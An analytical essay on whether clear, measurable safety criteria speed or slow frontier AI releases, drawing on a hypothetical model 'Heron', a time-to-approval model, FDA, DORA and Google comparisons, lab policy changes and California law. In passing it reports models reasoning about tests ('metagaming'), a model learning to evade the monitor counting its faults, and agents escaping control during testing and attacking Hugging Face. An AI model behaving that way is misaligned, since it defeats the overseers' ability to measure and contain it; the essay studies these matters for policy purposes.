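Vague rules may also make people more careful than they need to be. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, people who worked with drug and device companies described a "caution first" culture in which unclear regulation held up useful projects. But they complained about complex regulation as well as missing regulation, and even precise rules can leave a team unsure which ones apply to it. Interviews can't measure how much delay either problem causes.

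### Where the saved time can go

Writing the 2,000 reworded requests, defining a successful block, running the tests and checking the results can take more work than expected. But a separate team can do much of it while Heron is still in training, so it may add salary costs without delaying the launch. Reviewers without a test still have to do some of the same thinking, but later and under more pressure.

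Fixed rules also delay some acceptable models, as the test requiring zero violations in 3,000 runs often would. A developer can soften such rules by allowing exceptions if the reasons are written down and somebody outside the product team approves them. An exception takes time too, but reviewers only have to argue about the evidence that fell short.

Tests also go out of date. OpenAI warns in the same post that an environment which looked realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A team that must pass an old test may therefore spend weeks on a result from which the reviewers learn very little.

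An old test can still be useful, though. OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in a test and in actual use. Models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in actual use than in comparable test cases. But the models with better test scores still tended to behave better in actual use. So the test could help OpenAI choose between two models, even though it didn't accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

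If Heron's developer only wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, a test that ranks them correctly is enough. But a release criterion such as "fewer than one violation in 1,000 runs" also requires the test to measure the rate accurately. Overestimating the rate will delay good models, and underestimating it will let bad ones through.

Finally, people who must meet a number may raise it without improving the model, for instance by training Heron on the test tasks. Secret tasks help, but they can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Experienced staff who talked to that model sensed that something was wrong, so a developer would lose more than it gained by cutting hands-on testing to make room for more scores.

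### A simple model of time to approval

Suppose a team builds a safeguard, submits it for review, and starts again whenever the reviewers reject it. Each attempt takes *t* days and has the same chance *p* of approval. The team then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

expected time to approval = *t* ÷ *p*.

With vague criteria, the team spends 10 days building and 5 days in review, and reviewers approve 60% of attempts, so the expected time is 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25 days. With clear criteria, the team spends 10 days building, 2 testing its own work and 3 in review, because the reviewers have less to work out. They approve 85% of attempts, so the expected time is 15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6 days.

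The numbers are invented, but they show where a saving would come from. An attempt takes 15 days in both cases because the shorter review offsets the time spent on self-testing, so the whole saving of 7.4 days comes from fewer rejections. If clear criteria didn't raise the chance of approval, the team would still need 25 days.

Self-testing can use up the saving. If it takes *s* days, clear criteria are faster only while

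(13 + *s*) ÷ 0.85 < 25,

which means *s* must be less than 8.25. A team that spends more than about eight days testing each attempt would do better with the vague criteria, at least as far as speed is concerned.

| Criteria | Building | Self-testing | Review | Chance of approval | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10 days | 0 | 5 days | 60% | 25 days |
| Clear | 10 days | 2 days | 3 days | 85% | 17.6 days |
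| Clear, but review is no shorter | 10 days | 2 days | 5 days | 85% | 20 days |
| Clear, with heavy self-testing | 10 days | 10 days | 3 days | 85% | 27.1 days |
| Vague and stricter | 14 days | 0 | 5 days | 50% | 38 days |
| Clear and stricter | 14 days | 2 days | 3 days | 70% | 27.1 days |

The last two rows show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose a developer replaces its vague, lenient criteria with clear, strict ones. Its average time to approval rises from 25 days to 27, and engineers blame the new measurements. But if the developer had raised its standard and left the criteria vague, approval would have taken 38 days. The stricter standard therefore added 13 days, and making the criteria clear saved 11 of them.

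The model assumes that a second attempt takes as long as the first. Often it won't, because the engineers can keep most of what they built. If a repair takes 4 days instead of 10, approval takes an average of 21 days under the vague criteria and about 16.6 under the clear ones. The saving falls to 4.4 days, and self-testing cancels it at just under six days per attempt. Clear criteria therefore save the most time when a rejected team has to start over, as it may when engineers have to repeat a long reinforcement learning run.

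The chance of approval may also change from one attempt to the next. A team that learns its filter blocked 97.5% of requests knows how far it has to go, but would have to guess if it heard only "not robust enough." This makes clear criteria look better than they do in the model. They also look better when a company has to plan a launch, because the chance of needing at least three attempts is 16% under the vague criteria (0.4 × 0.4) and about 2% under the clear ones (0.15 × 0.15). A chief executive who has announced a date may care more about this risk than about the average.

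The time it takes to write the test counts against clear criteria. Suppose the same engineers need 30 days to write a test that saves them 7.4 days per release. They come out ahead only if they use it for at least five releases. If new models saturate it after three, writing it will have taken more time than it saved.

The model's most serious omission is whether the approvals were right. Clear criteria may raise the approval rate partly by letting through faults that a thoughtful reviewer would have caught. If withdrawing and repairing a bad AI model takes 60 days, the 7.4 days saved disappear once clear criteria raise the chance of such a release by about 12 percentage points (7.4 ÷ 60). For an AI model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, lost days would be the wrong measure.

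### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements, such as safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, "slow the pace of model releases", though they also give the company more confidence. Three months earlier, in its post on pacing model development, OpenAI had reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security rules.

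Those delays came from work staff had to do whether or not anyone measured the result, such as removing shared services that an attacker might exploit. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it takes to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", Business Today reported.

This is evidence that strict requirements slow research when a company has to build the safeguards after adopting the rule, but not that clear requirements do. An equally strict but vague rule would have required much the same engineering, and staff would also have had to guess when they had done enough. OpenAI paused some of this work for weeks, but it introduced the pauses, the new security and the stricter evidence at almost the same time, so it isn't possible to tell from this case how much delay each one caused.

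OpenAI also has a reason to talk about delays. It wants other developers to accept common standards, and a company that has already made sacrifices for such standards is in a better position to ask others to accept them. The statement may still be true, and investors probably dislike reading about delays, which is some reason to believe it.

The most useful figure is OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference is the computing a model does when it produces answers or takes actions. The overhead varies a good deal between jobs and presumably rises when the first layer of monitoring passes more cases to the later layers, which use more compute.

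The 20% applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing. Suppose a training run uses 70 units of computing for the model's attempts at tasks and 30 for adjusting its weights. Monitoring the attempts adds 14 units, so the run would take about 14% longer on the same computers. A run consisting entirely of monitored inference would take 20% longer. The extra computing is expensive at OpenAI's scale, but it causes a smaller delay than repeating the run.

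Monitoring alarms can also delay a run. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is clear and quite strict, because any remaining doubt counts as a reason to stop. If false alarms stopped a run twice a week for four hours each, it would lose 8 of 168 hours, or about 5%. OpenAI's 20% figure covers computing, not these interruptions.

Anthropic used to allow at most three months between full assessments. That limit was clear and easy to check, but teams could meet it while the quality of the assessments suffered, so the company extended it to six months in 2024.

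Anthropic still sets targets. In its July 2026 policy, it credits earlier versions with acting as a "forcing function", meaning that they pushed people to finish safety work they might otherwise have put off. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, is meant to have the same effect. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and promises to grade its progress publicly, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

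One of Anthropic's goals is for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The testers can choose how to reach this goal, so it is less likely than a testing schedule to fill their time with routine work. But Anthropic could make the goal easier to meet by paying outsiders less. Anthropic is also judging its own policy when it praises forcing functions, and it gives no measurement of how much sooner the work got done.

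Comparing developers wouldn't easily show whether measurable criteria speed up or slow down engineering. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller AI developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their safety policies, unlike most other developers. If xAI released models faster than Anthropic, the benchmarks might be the reason, but so might a lower standard, a different approach to risk or more computers.

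A developer could study the effect of clear criteria on its own releases by introducing them for misuse filters in January and for monitoring in July, while keeping the required level of protection the same. It would record how many days each submission took, why reviewers rejected it and what went wrong after release. If filter approvals sped up in January but monitoring approvals did not until July, the clearer criteria would be a likely explanation. The developer would need enough submissions to distinguish a real change from luck, which is more realistic for safeguards and minor updates than for new flagship models.

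### Medical devices and published guidelines

The best evidence for clear criteria comes from medicine. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Harvard Business School economist Ariel Stern, examines FDA approvals of high-risk medical devices and compares the first devices of their kind with those that followed. The study uses 30 years of data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*.

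Pioneers spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follow-on device. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that delay hurts firms most when they are short of money.

Pioneers may wait longer because their technology is new and the reviewers need time to understand it. They may also wait longer because they don't know what to submit, in what form, or which clinical trials the FDA will accept. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a later paper on medical software, uses Stern's distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty.

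Stern found that a technology's novelty had little to do with approval times, but that publishing objective guidelines meaningfully shortened them. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory uncertainty slows approvals of novel devices*, she attributed the delays to missing guidelines, particularly for devices with new product codes (the FDA's device categories). This supports the engineer's claim that people work faster when they know what the reviewers want.

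There are two reasons for caution. First, the FDA didn't choose at random which devices would get guidelines. It may tend to write them after reviewing several similar products, when reviews would be getting faster anyway. Second, Stern's comparison covers only successful devices. Stern (2013) said of an early version of the study that the result applied to devices that were eventually approved and not later withdrawn for safety reasons. Their approval times can't show whether guidelines also discouraged weak applicants or helped unsafe devices get approved.

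The comparison with AI is closest for safeguards that developers reuse. Heron's filter against biological weapons resembles a follow-on device because earlier models had similar filters and testers know many of the attacks on them. A written standard could save each team from rediscovering what reviewers expect.

The comparison with medical devices is much weaker for a new kind of danger. When OpenAI had to define safeguards for a Critical cyber model in 2026, it could not draw on a dozen earlier reviews of such models. AI models also don't stay the same type of product for long, whereas a pacemaker guideline may remain useful for years. A developer that can't yet set a pass mark could still publish how its reviewers want evidence presented. That alone might save some time, since Stern identified uncertainty about "content and format" as one of the problems.

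Heron's engineers can also walk over to their reviewers and ask questions, whereas a device manufacturer applies to a government agency and may know little about how the agency judges applications. This informal contact already removes some of the uncertainty, so published criteria may save less time inside a company than they did at the FDA.

### Software changes and error budgets

DORA, a research programme that surveys organisations about how they deliver software, found that having a senior manager or an outside board approve software changes slowed delivery. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that more formal outside review led to fewer failed changes.

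sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness* quotes a passage from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, that reached the same conclusion about failures. The passage also reported that organisations with external approval took longer to restore service after a failure. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also judged such boards largely ineffective as a control at financial firms.

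According to DORA, teams that face a slow approval process save up their changes and release them together. A large release is more likely to contain a fault, and the fault is harder to trace. If the company responds by adding approvals, the releases grow even larger. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change as it is made, with automated tests to catch mistakes early.

This is evidence against slow, distant reviewers, not against clear criteria. DORA also found that teams performed better when they understood the approval process, even if the company kept a formal one. These teams knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident of getting through in reasonable time. A written rule doesn't guarantee this, as OpenAI's slowness in stopping a training run on 20 September showed.

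DORA's findings are correlations, and *Streamlining change approval* gives no effect sizes. A company with fragile systems may create a board because its changes keep failing, which would make the board look less useful than it is. A well-run company may have clear procedures, good engineers and modern tools, which makes it hard to tell how much the procedures contribute to its performance.

The larger problem is that frontier AI failures can differ from ordinary software failures. Engineers can quickly detect most bad software changes and reverse them, and a company makes enough changes to measure how often they fail. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights. If a board stopped one catastrophe in 10,000 changes and otherwise contributed nothing, a survey of ordinary failures would probably show no benefit.

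The point about bundling does apply to frontier AI. If each review takes two months, a developer has a reason to submit one large update instead of four small ones, and its reviewers then face a larger increase in ability each time. Automated checks during training would help avoid this and leave reviewers more time for the hard cases. DORA also warns against giving every change the same scrutiny.

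Even DORA keeps a role for senior people in decisions that trade time to market against business risk. Whether to launch Heron on 1 March with a leaky filter is such a decision. If the committee followed DORA's advice, it would stop reviewing routine test results but would still review the launch.

Google's "error budgets" combine a measurable criterion with the power to stop releases. Product managers set a target for how reliably a service must work, and a monitoring system measures its performance. The budget is the number of failures the target permits. If a service must answer 99.999% of a billion queries in a quarter, it may fail 10,000 of them. A fault that causes 2,000 failures uses up 20% of the budget. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out. Releases then stop for a time while engineers work on reliability.

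The rule influences developers before anyone enforces it. When the budget runs low, they ask for more testing themselves, because another fault could delay their next launch. Google describes such teams as "self-policing", but adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. The same would be true at Heron, where engineers have little reason to worry about a number that the chief executive can ignore.

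Google also aims to exceed a reliability target only slightly. If a service is far more reliable than its users need, its team has probably spent time on reliability that could have gone into new features. Teams that can't launch may even choose to loosen the target. Both practices make sense for a video site whose users can reload the page. For a safeguard against mass casualties, a developer should be glad to exceed the target by a wide margin, and wanting to launch would be a bad reason to lower it.

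*Embracing Risk* describes how Google uses error budgets but doesn't measure whether they made its teams faster. A frontier developer could still try the idea on minor faults. Heron's developer might tolerate 100 harmless mistakes per million runs, such as reading the wrong file, and stop releasing updates when monitors counted more. It would not make sense to count attacks on other companies against the same budget. Google similarly distinguishes between a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures, which engineers should fix promptly, and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, which may justify shutting down the whole service.

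Google can also count failures more easily, because its failed queries aren't disguised as successful ones. A model may learn to avoid the monitor that counts its mistakes. Heron could then appear to have most of its error budget left, and its engineers would keep releasing new versions at full speed.

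## What changes when the criteria are published

Heron's engineers can learn from an internal memo that their filter must block 99% of reworded requests. If the developer also publishes the figure, outsiders can compare it with the result in Heron's system card, and rivals can adopt it. The chief executive can still lower it to 95% the week before the launch, but people will notice and ask why.

Anthropic calls public goals a "forcing function" because it thinks pressure from outsiders helps a company keep its commitments. A sceptic would expect a company under that pressure to make vague commitments, or to change them when they become hard to keep. Both could be right if companies keep only the easy ones.

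### What outsiders can check

When policies are public, anyone can compare two versions to see what changed, which is the easiest check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share a decision to deploy a model with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires them only to share it promptly after approving a Risk Report. The company's post explaining its February rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), does not mention this change.

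Even when a criterion is public, outsiders may need private information to check whether a company has applied it correctly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was public, but the data for applying it were not, so the company gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and a good deal of other internal information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

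According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, and the range extends well below and well above it, so even months of work with internal data left room for doubt about whether it had been reached.

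Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November, when it was about to list its shares, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

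METR's review may have prompted the change. But Anthropic had given its first warning before METR published, and a company that sells shares has a legal reason not to mislead investors about something this important. Because the criterion was public, METR, investors and Anthropic could at least answer the same question.

Other outsiders can't repeat METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that only a few invited experts can apply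 the published criterion.

### Whether rivals follow

Amodei has described how he encourages other developers to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top". This effect depends on publication, because a safety rule can't influence candidates who don't know about it.

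Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight. Google DeepMind's framework appeared in the same month as the Seoul commitments, so government pressure may explain it equally well. Anthropic has a stronger case for its influence on a specific safeguard, noting that some other companies have introduced filters against biological weapons similar to its own.

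Rivals can also copy weakened commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

### Goals that Anthropic met

Anthropic's main example of a forcing function is its third safety level, ASL-3, a set of safeguards against theft and against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The policy required these safeguards before the company could deploy a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic says this requirement led it to develop increasingly accurate filters. It put the safeguards into use in May 2025.

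That same month, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, so theft by a few employees hardly affected the risk. The argument may be correct, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it had to comply, which supports the sceptics. Publishing the criteria seems to have helped produce the filters, but it did not stop the company from making this exception.

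The roadmap's goal of matching or outdoing the bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks is a more recent test. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared the results with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

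Anthropic finished almost three months early on a research problem it wasn't sure it could solve. This is modest evidence that a public deadline works as a forcing function, since the company chose the goal, set the date and judged the result, and nobody knows when it would have finished without the deadline. A missed deadline would be more informative. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it, and it keeps its old goals online, so outsiders could at least see whether a goal had been weakened.

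### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

The jailbreak goal cost Anthropic some engineering work. A pause could cost it its position in the industry, and it treated that promise differently.

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 had fairly concrete instructions for what to do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from users or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause pre-training of any equally capable model until the security was ready.

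Version 3.0 removed the general commitment. Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. Suppose five companies sell similar models and one stops. If its customers move to the other four, the total risk hardly falls, and the company that stopped has less money for safety research and less influence over the rules.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this uncertainty left it with a weak case.

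Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a RAND report that found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Also, if crossing a threshold means a pause, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't.

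Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite and later became more positive, but they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would have less effect.

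Williams and Freund also argue that the old promise was weaker than most readers realised. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened this exception in 2024, and by version 2.2 a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Many people nevertheless believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

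Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. That seems right, but Anthropic had other options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level. Neither commitment would have let a careless rival dominate the industry. The collective-action argument also doesn't explain why executives no longer have to tell the board and the Trust before they proceed.

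The argument is also weaker for accidents in a company's own laboratory. Hackers who can no longer buy a helpful model from Anthropic may buy a similar one elsewhere, but if Anthropic stops a training run in which its agents might attack another company, those agents won't attack anyone, whatever OpenAI does.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required, at minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic dropped that as a condition for itself in February and determined in November that it had met a similar threshold. It had said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". This is the clearest case on record of a developer withdrawing a published criterion when it was about to apply. It is also what one would expect if Anthropic was telling the truth when it said it couldn't meet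 some requirements alone.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two cases, while it clearly leads and when every competitor with such a model can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to try to match a single rival's better safeguard, but only if it could adopt that safeguard at similar or lower cost.

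After the November determination, Anthropic probably has a highly capable model or will imminently have one. A clear lead is much harder to establish because, by Amodei's estimate, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The other promise to delay doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor is careless. So Anthropic has promised no delay if several companies are close together and some of them have weak safeguards, which is the situation it fears and perhaps the one it is in.

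In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, although neither promise clearly required it to. An outsider who relied on the written conditions would have underestimated how cautious the company would be, but would have had no grounds to complain if it had gone ahead.

Once a model is determined to be highly capable, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it, even if the determination doesn't stop a training run.

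### Exceptions for a careless rival

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has its own exception for when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

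Suppose Heron's developer adopts the same clause, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks only 80% of reworded requests. The developer could lower its requirement from 99% to 85% if it judged that this hardly affected the overall risk, but it would have to stay above 80%, as would a third company with the same clause. The clause therefore prevents companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it still lets careful developers lower their standards almost to the level of the worst one.

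Neither Anthropic's old footnote nor its current policy sets such a floor, but the current policy requires more explanation. When the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also considers the industry's overall risk high, the report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. A developer could combine OpenAI's limit on how far safeguards may fall with Anthropic's requirement that more people agree.

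It is unclear how long OpenAI's clause will last. In August 2026, the company said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the old text, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra, and it doesn't appear to have published the new one by the end of November.

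OpenAI has said publicly for more than three months that its main safety document needs replacing, while continuing to apply it. During the rewrite, outsiders can't tell which parts of the old text still guide decisions. Engineers may already know the new rules, and the company may be following stricter ones than it has published, but outsiders can't hold it to rules it hasn't published.

### What the law adds to a promise

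A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation. Lawmakers have begun to add penalties, and Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform these laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Each developer sets its own thresholds, but it must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

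If the developer promises in its framework that the filter will block 99% of reworded requests and then releases Heron at 97.5%, it has broken SB 53 as well as its promise. If it promises only "robust" filters, a court would have to decide what "robust" means. The law therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

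The developer can also change its promise. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it requires the developer to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Heron's developer could lower its standard to 95% on 20 February, release Heron on 1 March and publish its explanation on 22 March.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a separate document for regulators. Anthropic says it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the most important measures, and it addresses legal requirements elsewhere when they differ. This is sensible, since statutes define catastrophic risk in their own ways. But it may also let a company put its ambitious goals in one document and its enforceable promises in another. SB 53 partly limits this by prohibiting materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

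New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach with shorter deadlines and higher fines. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. Repeated violations can bring fines of up to $3 million.

The European Union relies less on public scrutiny. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risks. But the code sets more substantive requirements. Signatories must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, proceed only if the model meets that standard, and normally use independent outside evaluators.

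| Rule | What developers publish | Who reviews | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | Framework; report with each new frontier model, including summaries of risk assessments | The developer, which must disclose any role for outsiders; the state receives summaries about internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act (New York, from 2027)** | Framework and reports similar to California's | The developer, with a new state office overseeing it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
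| **EU code of practice** | Summaries, where necessary | The developer, usually with independent evaluators; the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **White House Accord** | No enforceable duty | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

California's $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, the minimum for the state's main duties, and minutes of revenue for the largest developers. The European maximum, 3% of annual worldwide revenue, equals about 11 days of revenue. Delaying one model costs a company only part of its sales, so the European fine could exceed the profit from launching early. California's fine alone probably couldn't, unless the attorney general proved many violations.

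President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Nobody can enforce it in court, so, like Anthropic's roadmap, it relies on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. It may still have some effect, since each company signed in front of its main rivals. Amodei wrote that it advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed, and OpenAI cited it when it announced its November assessments.

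### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

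The reported claims rest on older and broader laws than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. As part of the second claim, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

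If a court accepts that argument, a company could be liable for a reassuring blog post as well as for its official framework. The consequences could also go well beyond a $1 million fine, because Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

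OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta's office disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

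The case could make developers more careful about what they promise, which would be useful if it stopped them from claiming controls they don't have. It could also make them disclose less. Bonta's office is using against OpenAI what it says is the company's own admission that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. In September, OpenAI had adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A cautious lawyer might now advise against that policy. Laws that require every developer to report serious incidents reduce this problem, because staying silent then carries a legal risk too.

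### How each rule affects release dates

None of the three laws in the table sets a waiting period between the end of testing and release. California lets a developer publish its report on the day it launches the model. Large developers already write system cards for most models, so the report should add little time. The requirement does make it harder to skip a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model based on the computing power used to train it, not on the company's description.

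If the review could take place during a fixed waiting period, the rule would add less delay than it seems to, and mainly for developers whose reviews are quick. Suppose the law required 14 days between finishing Heron and releasing it. If the safety committee needed 21 days anyway, the rule would add no delay. If the committee needed only 5, the rule would add 9 days, which would give the committee a reason to look more closely.

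Members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. An annual audit of a company's procedures needn't delay any particular model, but an audit of the finished model might. If auditors had the 30 days that Anthropic gives its outside reviewers, and started at the same time as Heron's committee, they would add 9 days to the committee's 21. If they started only after the committee had finished, they would add all 30. This choice of timing could matter more to developers than the audit itself.

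Revising a public framework takes work too. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and each needed the board's approval and a public explanation. The law adds little delay, since California allows the explanation to follow the change. A company that wants to avoid frequent revisions could write a more flexible framework, but it would lose some of the clarity that helps its engineers.

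Legal caution is the hardest drawback to estimate. Lawyers may spend days on the wording of a system card, or hold up a launch because the test results don't quite match a published promise. In Heron's case, the promise would be published to cause that second kind of delay. The engineers might have told the chief executive in February that 97.5% was below the standard, only to be told that the launch would go ahead. He would have found it harder to ignore a lawyer who told him that the release would violate California law.
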